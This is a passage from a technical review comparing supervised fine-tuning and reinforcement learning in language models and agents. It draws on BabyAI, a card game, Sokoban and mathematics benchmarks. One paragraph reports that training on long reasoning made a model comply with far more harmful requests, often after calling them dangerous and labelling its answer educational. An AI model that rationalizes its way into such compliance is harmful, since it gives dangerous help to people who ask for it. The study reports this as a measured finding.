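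Replacing each thought with an arbitrary code, such as "17 4 2" for "open red door to explore", would directly test the role of language. Hu and Clune do not report this comparison. If the codes worked as well as the thoughts, the benefit would come from knowing the subgoal. Language might still matter if shared words, such as "red" in two different thoughts, helped the policy combine familiar subgoals in new ways.

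They also did not test the control used in the maze experiments, a policy that predicts the thoughts but does not use them to choose its actions. *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction* (2023) provides some evidence from BabyAI. It added the prediction of language instructions as an extra training loss, on a version of BossLevel where the agent sees the whole grid. The extra loss raised success on new missions from 41.4% to 73.4% with 50,000 demonstrations, from 39.8% to 56.2% with 25,000, and from 38.4% to only 40.2% with 12,500.

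Each of those figures comes from a single run, but a gain of 32 points is large enough to suggest that predicting the demonstrator's language can improve a policy's internal features even if the policy never acts on its predictions. The larger mazes showed the opposite result, perhaps because a search grid nearly determines the right move, whereas a BabyAI instruction leaves most of the navigation to the policy. Later experiments on robots more carefully separated the effect of learning to predict language from the effect of acting on the predictions.

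Human narration would be a harder test than the solver's thoughts. Hu and Clune propose learning from online videos in which people talk while they play games such as Minecraft. The solver's thoughts are complete, use a small set of phrases and appear at exactly the right step. A person may leave out the obvious, mention a decision several seconds late, or say something irrelevant to the game, such as asking viewers to subscribe. The bursts of random thoughts and actions in the BabyAI data imitate the irrelevant remarks but not the omissions or delays. *Thought Cloning* (2025), a summary from the Vector Institute, where both researchers worked, still described training on such videos as something they envisioned.

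### The missing comparison with RL

Hu and Clune cite the limits of RL agents as motivation for their method, but they compared it only with other forms of imitation. Their results therefore don't show whether RL would handle the harder missions better than behavioral cloning does, or whether practice through RL would make thought supervision unnecessary.

Earlier BabyAI work doesn't fill the gap. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained RL agents on six of the easier levels and measured how many episodes they needed to reach 99% success. On one single-room level, RL needed about 1.4 to 1.6 million episodes, while cloning needed about 200,000 to 240,000 demonstrations. Across the six levels, they reported that RL needed roughly two to ten times as many episodes as cloning needed demonstrations. Hui and colleagues' improved network reduced the number of RL episodes by up to a factor of three,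 but they too ran RL only on the six easiest levels. Both studies measured how much training agents needed to learn familiar tasks, which is little evidence of how well they would perform on unfamiliar ones.

BossLevel would be difficult to learn by RL from scratch. In these studies, an agent earned a reward only after completing the whole mission, and the reward was larger if it finished sooner. An untrained agent would rarely complete four tasks in the right order across nine rooms, so most of its attempts would earn no reward to learn from.

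A more practical experiment would give the two cloned policies the same amount of RL practice on ordinary missions. If this closed the gap on the harder missions, practice could substitute for the solver's thoughts. If the gap remained, the policy trained on thoughts would have learned something from them that it does not learn from reward on ordinary missions.

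## The first language-model comparisons and the explanations offered

Hu and Clune's gridworld study did not include RL, but language models make it fairly easy to compare RL with imitation. A researcher can train one copy of a pretrained model with SFT and another with RL, then test both on a changed task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025) did this and reached the conclusion in its title. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), this became the prevailing view and prompted much of the later work on RL's advantage.

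### The two tasks and their rules

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT, then continued training copies of the resulting model with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. Their "RL" results therefore come from SFT followed by PPO, an RL algorithm.

In the first task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must combine their numbers, using each exactly once, into a formula that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these face cards. The prompt states which rule applies.

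In the hand ace, 3, 6, king, the king is worth 10 under the training rule, so 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 makes 24. Under the test rule the king is worth 13, so the same formula gives 33, and the model needs a different one to make 24, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigates real city streets by following written directions. It turns by naming a compass direction in training, but in the test it must choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". One sample instruction, "turn right to face northwest", contains the word the model needs under either rule.

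A checking program flags wrong answers, and the model can try again, with up to five attempts per hand and two per navigation step. The navigation simulator moves on only after a correct action, so every scored step lies on the expert's route. This is close to the test suggested earlier for separating the two kinds of shift, so a low score must come mainly from the new rule.

### Scores on the changed tasks

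| Task and change | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, new turn commands | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new turn commands | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
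| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The navigation scores under new turn commands are the share of correct steps. The other rows give the share of hands or whole routes completed.

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every score. The largest fall, from 80.8% to 1.3%, may come mostly from the model's habit of using compass directions. Chu and colleagues show an overtrained SFT model answering "northwest" when the prompt allows only left and right. The routes they print all begin with a turn, and two wrong answers end the attempt. A model that kept using compass words would fail at the first step and never reach the stretches where "forward" is correct under both rules. That is still a failure to follow the stated rule, but it doesn't mean the model had forgotten how to navigate.

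The card-game changes are much smaller, and even the RL model failed on 85% of hands. The sample prompts for the new card rule are also contradictory, because the task description gives the new values while the notes on output format still list face cards as 10. If the actual test prompts had the same contradiction, the task would have been harder for both models.

Practice at using feedback seems to have mattered. When Chu and colleagues allowed the RL model only one attempt per hand, its score under the new card values rose by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten. The SFT examples contained only correct first answers, so the SFT model did not practice using feedback. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on text-only card examples that included mistakes and feedback, but performance under the new rule still declined.

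The image tests are harder to interpret. The new-city benchmark has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. RL's gain is still large, but SFT's decline is only one route. In the card game with images, SFT did poorly even under the training rule, staying below about 30% across ten further runs with different settings. RL trained card recognition directly, since the reward subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards, although Chu and colleagues describe the improvement in this skill as a by-product of RL.

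### The choice of starting checkpoint

On the text card game, every run failed when Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model, without SFT. The model wrote long, rambling replies, in one case starting a computer program to search for the answer, and the checker could not extract anything to reward. RL also failed after too much SFT. On navigation with images, it could not rescue a checkpoint that already scored below 1% under the new rule.

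In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with many more checkpoints. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving. RL recovered much of the loss but generally did not beat the earlier peak. In the card game, RL helped only when started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of training-rule hands. Outside that range, nearly all attempts earned the same kind of reward, which gave PPO little to learn from.

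Chu and colleagues' starting checkpoint may therefore have already been past its peak, in which case part of RL's gain was recovery of performance lost during SFT. But comparing RL with SFT's peak gives SFT an advantage, because finding that checkpoint requires test scores under the new rule. An engineer who didn't know how the rule would change could not have picked it from the training loss or the held-out loss.

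### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test than a change of card values. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they asked whether training on mathematics helps or harms other abilities. They first compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that the RL-trained ones transferred better. Those models also differed in their data and starting points, so they then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. The SFT model learned to copy correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL model's reward depended only on its final answer.

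| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

SFT transferred well to planning and badly to most tasks that need little reasoning. Some of the lower scores on those tasks may reflect a change in style rather than a loss of ability. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its reply with words like "Hmm" and "Wait", apparently copied from the teacher's mathematical reasoning.

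Huan and colleagues also report a *transferability index*, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, so a small gain in mathematics inflates it. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without extended thinking, had an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model was better at three of the four tasks. The individual benchmark scores are a better guide than the index.

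Both methods used the same problems, but SFT trained the model to copy another model's solutions, while RL trained it on its own. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching the SFT data to RL's budget of attempts closes the gap between the two methods.

### Staying close to the starting model

One explanation for RL's advantage is that it changes the model less. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* between the original model π₀ and the trained model π,

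$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two give every answer y to prompt x the same probability. Huan and colleagues measured 0.084 for their RL model on MATH500 and 0.372 for the SFT model trained without extended thinking. This is a correlation, since they did not change the divergence to see what happened to transfer.

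Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then measured how much ability each had lost on unrelated tasks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less than those trained by imitation. To find out why, they built a small problem in which a network receives an image of a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity (odd or even).

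Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. RL rewards every even digit, so it can raise all five to 0.2. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every even picture "0" moves all the probability to that one digit. Both networks are then always right, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 after RL and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 after SFT.

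Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if a model samples its own answers and keeps only the correct ones, the result is the nearest distribution to the original that is always correct. Under further assumptions that neural networks do not strictly meet, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest correct policy the model can represent. The proof measures distance with the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the trained model and π₀ is the original. In the digit problem, however, both directions of the divergence predicted forgetting almost equally well, accounting for 93% and 96% of its variation. In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) accounted for 71%.

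Three interventions support the explanation:

- **Choosing the nearest labels.** In the digit problem, they calculated the correct labels that would move the network least and used them for SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL.
- **Copying an RL-trained model.** SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL itself.
- **Separating RL's two differences from SFT.** On the science questions, they trained one model only on its own correct answers, ignoring the wrong ones. It behaved like full RL. Another model learned from stored examples of both good and bad answers, and it behaved like SFT.

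The last result helps answer the opening question of whether RL's advantage comes from the source of its data or from penalizing bad attempts. At least on this task, RL led to less forgetting because it trained on the model's own data.

Chu and colleagues observed more than forgetting. Staying near the starting checkpoint could explain why navigation accuracy under the new commands didn't fall below 80.8% during RL, but not why it rose to 91.8%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* similarly notes that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones.

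### Unlikely tokens in the SFT gradient

In August 2025, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed that the trouble lies in how SFT weights its examples. Let y* be the expert's answer to prompt x. SFT adjusts the weights θ in the direction that raises log π_θ(y* | x). One can write that direction as an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

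The indicator **1**[y = y*] is 1 when the model's answer equals the expert's and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and the two probabilities in that term cancel. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly, multiplied by a weight of 1/π. The weight is 2 if the model gives the expert's answer a probability of 0.5, and 100 if the probability is 0.01.

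Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes training unstable and pushes the model to fit rare answers too closely. Their remedy, *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), multiplies the loss for each token by the model's current probability p_t for that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here sg means that training treats the factor as a constant. DFT therefore maximizes the probability of each expert token instead of its logarithm. SFT pushes up the network's raw score for that token with a strength of 1 − p_t, and DFT with a strength of p_t(1 − p_t). For a token with a probability of 0.9, the two strengths are nearly equal, at 0.10 and 0.09. At a probability of 0.01, they are 0.99 for SFT and about 0.01 for DFT, so DFT largely ignores tokens to which the model gives very low probability.

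The derivation alone does not show that SFT is faulty, because the 1/π weight exactly offsets how rarely the model produces low-probability answers. SFT's gradient with respect to each raw score (logit) also never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Whether the weight harms generalization has to be tested by experiment, and DFT does this by removing the weight.

After training on 100,000 worked problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five mathematics benchmarks with DFT and 18.0% with SFT, up from 15.9% before training. On the AIME 2024 competition, SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. In a separate test, the smaller model scored 35.4% after training with DFT on its own correct answers, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question.

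But the version of DFT that worked weights the loss on each token by that token's probability, whereas the derivation above uses the probability of the whole answer. Weighting by the whole answer left the model at 15.8%, no better than before training, because such probabilities are so small that the loss almost vanishes. One can repeat the derivation for single tokens, but the preceding text still comes from the expert, so the result is not the gradient that RL follows. DFT's results show that putting less weight on unlikely tokens can help, but not that 1/π explains the difference between SFT and RL.

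DFT also made the model worse at learning facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact the model doesn't know is a surprising sequence of tokens, which DFT makes it ignore. The same could happen with an unfamiliar rule, but Wu and colleagues did not test DFT on changed rules like those in the card game.

### Changes inside the network

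Jin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. A weight matrix can be split into a set of directions (*singular vectors*) and the strength of each (*singular values*). The strengths hardly changed during SFT or RL, but the directions rotated, and this rotation correlated with the loss and recovery of accuracy under new rules. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied this idea by penalizing changes to the most important directions during SFT, to preserve abilities outside the training data. The method also provided strong starting points for later RL.

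In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how SFT and RL change a model's *features*, recurring patterns of internal activity that a separate network extracts. SFT quickly created many specialized features, while RL mostly kept the original ones. They then identified 50 features in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that were more active after RL on questions that RL had taught it to answer. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of such questions, depending on the benchmark. Turning them up in the original model made it answer 21% to 38% of such questions correctly.

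This is an intervention, but the choice of questions exaggerates its effect. The RL model had answered all of them correctly and the original model none, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. Even a random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Disturbing 50 randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the identified features.

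### Learning to reject wrong answers

RL may also teach a model when to try again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, trained models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested them on three-digit numbers multiplied by progressively longer ones. The SFT examples included self-correction. The two methods did about equally well up to 3 × 5 digits, and then separated:

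| Digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 8 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with self-correction | 94% | 49% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 90% | 72% | 53% | 34% |

Zhao and colleagues describe each model by three probabilities: that an attempt is correct (p), that the model accepts a correct attempt (c), and that it rejects a wrong one and tries again (w). If these stay the same from one attempt to the next, its final accuracy is

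$$\frac{p\,c}{1-\left[p(1-c)+(1-p)w\right]}$$

The RL model kept rejecting 40% to 60% of its wrong answers even on the hardest problems, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell toward zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better judgment is the main reason RL generalized better.

For the largest gap, however, their own formula suggests that most of the difference comes from better first attempts. The SFT model accepted nearly all its answers, so its first attempts at 3 × 7 digits must have been right only about 4% of the time. If it had also rejected 60% of its wrong answers, its accuracy would have risen to about 9%, far below the RL model's 72%. The evidence for their explanation is also a mathematical model fitted to the results, and no experiment changed the rejection rate without changing the attempts.

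## The language-model comparison repeated with different training data

The SFT examples in Chu and colleagues' card game always counted face cards as 10, so a model could learn to ignore the rule in the prompt. Three research groups have since tested how much of SFT's poor performance comes from such choices in the training setup. They kept the SFT loss and changed the demonstrations, the length of training or the number of solutions per problem. Each group found conditions in which SFT matched or beat the group's RL baseline, although the best demonstrations often came from models trained with RL.

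### A test with misleading instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training puzzles had one box on a six-by-six grid, and a search program supplied the correct moves. The prompt named the four actions "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the models learned to output the next move without any reasoning.

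Qwen then solved 98% of new puzzles of this kind. When the prompt renamed the actions, for example by using "1" for up and "2" for down, it solved none. The unfamiliar prompt might have disrupted Qwen's ability to solve the puzzle, or Qwen might have found the right moves but written them in the old words.

To find out, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" environment. The prompt gives the new action names, but the scoring program accepts only the old ones, so a model that follows the prompt scores zero. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, which means they were still using the old names. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never varied in training. Early in training they had mostly used the new names when the prompt gave them, so further SFT had suppressed that ability.

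This explanation fits only one of the two models in the card game. Llama solved no hands when the face cards were worth 5, but it scored 68% in the fake version, which still counted them as 10. Qwen's score fell from 61% under the old rule to 23% under the new one, but it scored only 1% in the fake version. Qwen was not still using the old values, so something else must explain much of its decline.

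### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways, first by varying the instructions. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the action names with four random words and defined those words in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9. The model could then get a low loss only by using the rule in the instructions.

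The second change added a chain of thought to each answer. They trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, sampled 16 responses to each question, and kept the correct ones.

For comparison, they also trained the original models with GRPO, after ten updates of SFT on the reasoning examples. Without this warm-up, the models rarely earned any reward. The table gives the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

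| Test | SFT on answers | Answers, varied prompts | SFT on reasoning | Reasoning, varied prompts | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 98% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Actions renamed as letters | 0% | 92% | 73% | 97% | 76% |
| Actions renamed as numbers | 0% | 89% | 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Actions renamed as mixed symbols | 0% | 84% | 22% | 100% | 55% |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 64% | 53% | 53% | 74% | 34% |
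| Two boxes | 35% | 33% | 57% | 58% | 36% |
| Ten-by-ten grid and two boxes | 19% | 9% | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| Card game, as in training | 61% | 78% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Face cards all worth 5 | 23% | 71% | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
| Some numbers from 14 to 19 | 2% | 3% | 80% | 84% | 69% |
| Five cards instead of four | 0% | 1% | 26% | 29% | 22% |

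Training on varied prompts almost eliminated the failure on renamed actions, even when the data contained no reasoning. It did not help with harder puzzles, where scores fell slightly.

They also barely helped when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the test that Chu and colleagues used. That test changes the rule and also requires arithmetic with numbers that never came up in training. The model with varied prompts could apply a new rule when the resulting numbers were familiar, as when the face cards were worth 5.

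Reasoning helped with the harder tests, raising success from 2% to 80% on hands with large numbers and from 35% to 57% on puzzles with two boxes, although it lowered the score on the larger grid with one box. It also helped with changed instructions, perhaps because the model can restate the rule from the prompt in its written solution before applying it. In the card game, adding varied prompts to the reasoning data gained only a few more points. Some of the benefit may come from the amount of data, since the reasoning data could include several correct responses to the same question.

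Varied prompts work because the training data vary what the test changes. Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment had a similar remedy, moving the coin in a few of the training levels. In both cases the designer has to guess in advance what might change. For example, a model trained with random action names has never seen a version of Sokoban in which the player can pull boxes.

Lin and colleagues also added a penalty to SFT for moving the network's weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the renamed Sokoban puzzles instead of none, but its success under the old names fell from 92% to 77%. This experiment changed the distance from the starting model directly, whereas Huan and colleagues only measured it. The result supports the idea that staying close to the starting model preserves the ability to follow instructions. But the penalty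 also hindered learning, especially in the card game, where Llama with the strongest penalty solved only 15% of hands under the training rule.

### Longer training on mathematics

In April 2026, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* revisited Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT on mathematics transfers poorly to other subjects. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with a large improvement in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then continued for seven more passes. These are the average scores of three training runs:

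| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

SFT sharply reduced the model's ability to follow instructions at first, so an engineer who stopped after one pass would conclude that the training had damaged it. After eight passes, that ability was slightly better than before training.

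Answer length helps explain the dip. On the science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens before training to 23,300 after 20 updates, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, so many early ones were probably cut off. The model seems to have learned to reason at length before it learned to reach a conclusion, so part of the dip may come from unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge.

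Jin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the card game, where accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined. The training data could explain the difference. The card-game examples always stated the same rule, so longer training gave the model more practice at ignoring it, while the mathematics examples contained long reasoning that took many updates to learn. But even with the mathematics examples, scores eventually fell in most subjects, including mathematics, when the model was trained for 16 passes at double the learning rate, held constant.

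The scores depended on how often problems were repeated as well as on the number of updates. In one comparison, two models each received 640 updates of the same size. The model that saw about 2,500 problems eight times each scored 59.9% on the science questions, while the model that saw all 20,480 problems once scored 46.8%.

### The quality of the solutions and the strength of the model

The same researchers tested four sets of about 20,000 examples on Qwen3-14B-Base. Three used the same mathematics problems with different solutions. The fourth used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

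| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Model's solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, reasoning removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Without the reasoning, the model lost most of its gains in mathematics and programming. Countdown requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on it improved the model's mathematics more than training on real problems without reasoning did. The researchers suggest that the model transferred a procedure of trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails. In BabyAI, by contrast, thought supervision helped with longer missions in the same world rather than with a different subject.

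The benefit also depended on the starting model. Training on Countdown raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, by less than a point. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse at MATH500 after training on the long mathematics solutions. Its answers averaged 16,800 tokens, about three times the length of the 14-billion-parameter model's. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then imitated careful checking without making progress, repeating its check of the same three numbers dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

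Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. The researchers gave them 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards, but with only 23.3% when the training solutions omitted the reasoning. The model trained on reasoning often noted that a request was dangerous, described its answer as educational, and then complied. The researchers suggest that it had learned to persist despite obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. They did not report this test for models trained with RL, so the result does not show that SFT harms safety more than RL does.

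### Matching the number of attempts

Hou and colleagues (November 2026) examined how much data each method receives. A typical comparison uses the same problems for both methods, but SFT trains on one correct solution to each problem, while RL trains on several attempts. When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL, the model made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. This raised its average score on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

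They took SFT solutions from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a larger model. The other was the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had just completed RL. They first matched SFT to RL by problem, with one correct solution for each problem the source could solve, or about 15,000 solutions. This left SFT well behind. They then gave SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had found during training, about 39,600 in total, and SFT came close to RL. Finally, they added about 98,600 *wrong* attempts, so that SFT had as many examples as RL had made attempts. The average scores outside mathematics were:

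| Source of the SFT data | One solution per problem | As many examples as RL's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 90% Qwen3-14B, 10% RL-trained copy | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% Qwen3-14B, 90% RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained copy only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With one solution per problem, the best mixture took 70% from the RL-trained copy and scored 40.1. With the larger datasets, the best mixture took 90% and scored 44.4, compared with 43.8 for RL. Hou and colleagues say that SFT can generalize even better than RL, but the 0.6-point difference is too small to support that claim. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and they trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.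 It is safer to treat the mixture and RL as tied in both experiments.

Before Hou and colleagues enlarged the datasets, most of RL's lead in the averages came from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, RL scored 45.7, while SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1. Most of the test's questions have ten options, so random guesses would score around 10. A score of 1.1 suggests that the scoring program usually failed to find an answer in the expected form. Without these two tests, the 70% mixture averages 44.5 and RL averages 44.7. SFT with one solution per problem may therefore have been nearly as good as RL at reasoning but worse at presenting its answers.

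More examples also mean more computation, so as a control, Hou and colleagues repeated SFT on smaller datasets until the computation was about equal. These models did worse than the model trained once on the full dataset. This seems to conflict with *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, which found that repetition works better than covering more data once. But that paper added new problems, while Hou and colleagues added new solutions to the same problems. Long solutions from a different model may also take more repetition to learn than solutions from an RL-trained copy of the same model.

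Copying wrong attempts does no harm, apparently because a model can learn useful steps through SFT even from an attempt that ends in a wrong answer. When Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B examine 10,000 wrong attempts from each source, it judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with new correct ones didn't improve the average score, which went from 43.7 to 43.4.

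### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues propose that larger datasets help because they include more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution and found 138, from parity arguments to generating functions. A few were very common and many were rare. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One solution per problem from the RL-trained copy covered 101 methods, eight per problem covered 132, and RL's own attempts during training covered 137.

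To test whether the rare methods matter, the researchers trained a model on solutions that used only the more common ones. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the unrestricted data used the rare methods 550 times, and the restricted model used them 455 times. Counting only correct answers, the drop was steeper, from 108 to 40. The training data therefore affected which methods the model used on other subjects. But these counts don't measure overall scores, so they don't show how much of SFT's improvement comes from the rare methods. They also come from the two tests on which answer format seems to have distorted the scores.

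The accompanying theorem is one of the few that compare SFT with RL on a changed task. It assumes a simplified setting in which each question has K correct answers, each with a clue that points to it. Training prompts contain a mixture of clues, so any of the K answers is correct, but test prompts contain only one clue, so only one answer is correct. Similarly, several methods might solve a geometry problem until someone removes the information that all but one of them need.

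Let p_k be the share of the SFT examples for a question that use answer k. One answer is common and the rest are rare. Hou and colleagues prove that, for large K:

- RL gives the right answer on every such test, with an error of order 1/K³.
- SFT does equally well on answers with p_k ≥ 1/log K.
- SFT gives the right answer with a probability of at most 1/2 when p_k ≤ 1/K.

The proof assumes a transformer with a single attention layer, trained for a single step. The output layer already links every clue to its answer, so training only has to teach the network which words to attend to. The proof also assumes that RL receives the exact expected reward, including credit for answers the model would almost never produce. In practice, RL learns only from sampled answers, so it can't reward a method that never appears in them.

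The theorem also supports large datasets less than Hou and colleagues suggest, and is better evidence for balancing the methods in a dataset than for enlarging it. Its conditions concern the *share* of examples that use a method, whereas their coverage figures count how often it appears. Drawing more solutions from the same source raises the count but not the expected share. Because the shares for a question add up to 1, at most log K answers can meet the condition for SFT to succeed. With K = 1,000 and natural logarithms, that is six answers.

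### How much RL still contributed

One argument for RL is that the best SFT data depended on it. Lin and colleagues got their reasoning examples from a model they had trained with RL on the same tasks. In Hou and colleagues' larger datasets, training on solutions from Qwen3-14B alone closed only about 3 points of the 10-point gap between the starting model and RL. Replacing a tenth of those solutions with output from the RL-trained copy closed more than 7 points. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* got similar results with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model well known for its RL training.

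This reply is strong on whether one can do without RL in practice, but weaker on whether SFT *must* generalize badly, since the SFT loss stayed the same when the data improved. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that copying an RL-trained model causes no more forgetting than RL itself. RL may be valuable largely as a way to produce good data. The fix for renamed actions did not use RL, since the moves came from a search program and the new names from a list of random words.

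Another reply is that some of the RL baselines were weak. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, the model earned 1 point for matching the expert's next move and 0.1 for any other move in the right format, whether or not it solved the puzzle. This reward scored equally good alternatives as mistakes and gave no credit for recovering from a bad position, which removed much of what distinguishes RL from imitation. On puzzles of the type it was trained on, Llama solved 43% after RL, compared with 91% or more after SFT.

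Lin and colleagues also don't list an RL run with varied prompts. If RL used fixed prompts, it is fairer to compare it with SFT that used reasoning and fixed prompts. In that comparison, Qwen averages 67% after RL and 58% after SFT across the three sets of renamed actions. SFT still does better on the harder puzzles and throughout the card game, but the flawed reward makes the Sokoban results hard to interpret.

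The RL baseline in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also looks weak. The better of its two RL models scored 19.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 66.0% for SFT. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL from the same starting model. *Rethinking Generalization* cautions that its comparison matches the number of updates but not total computation, and that it does not establish a general advantage for SFT.

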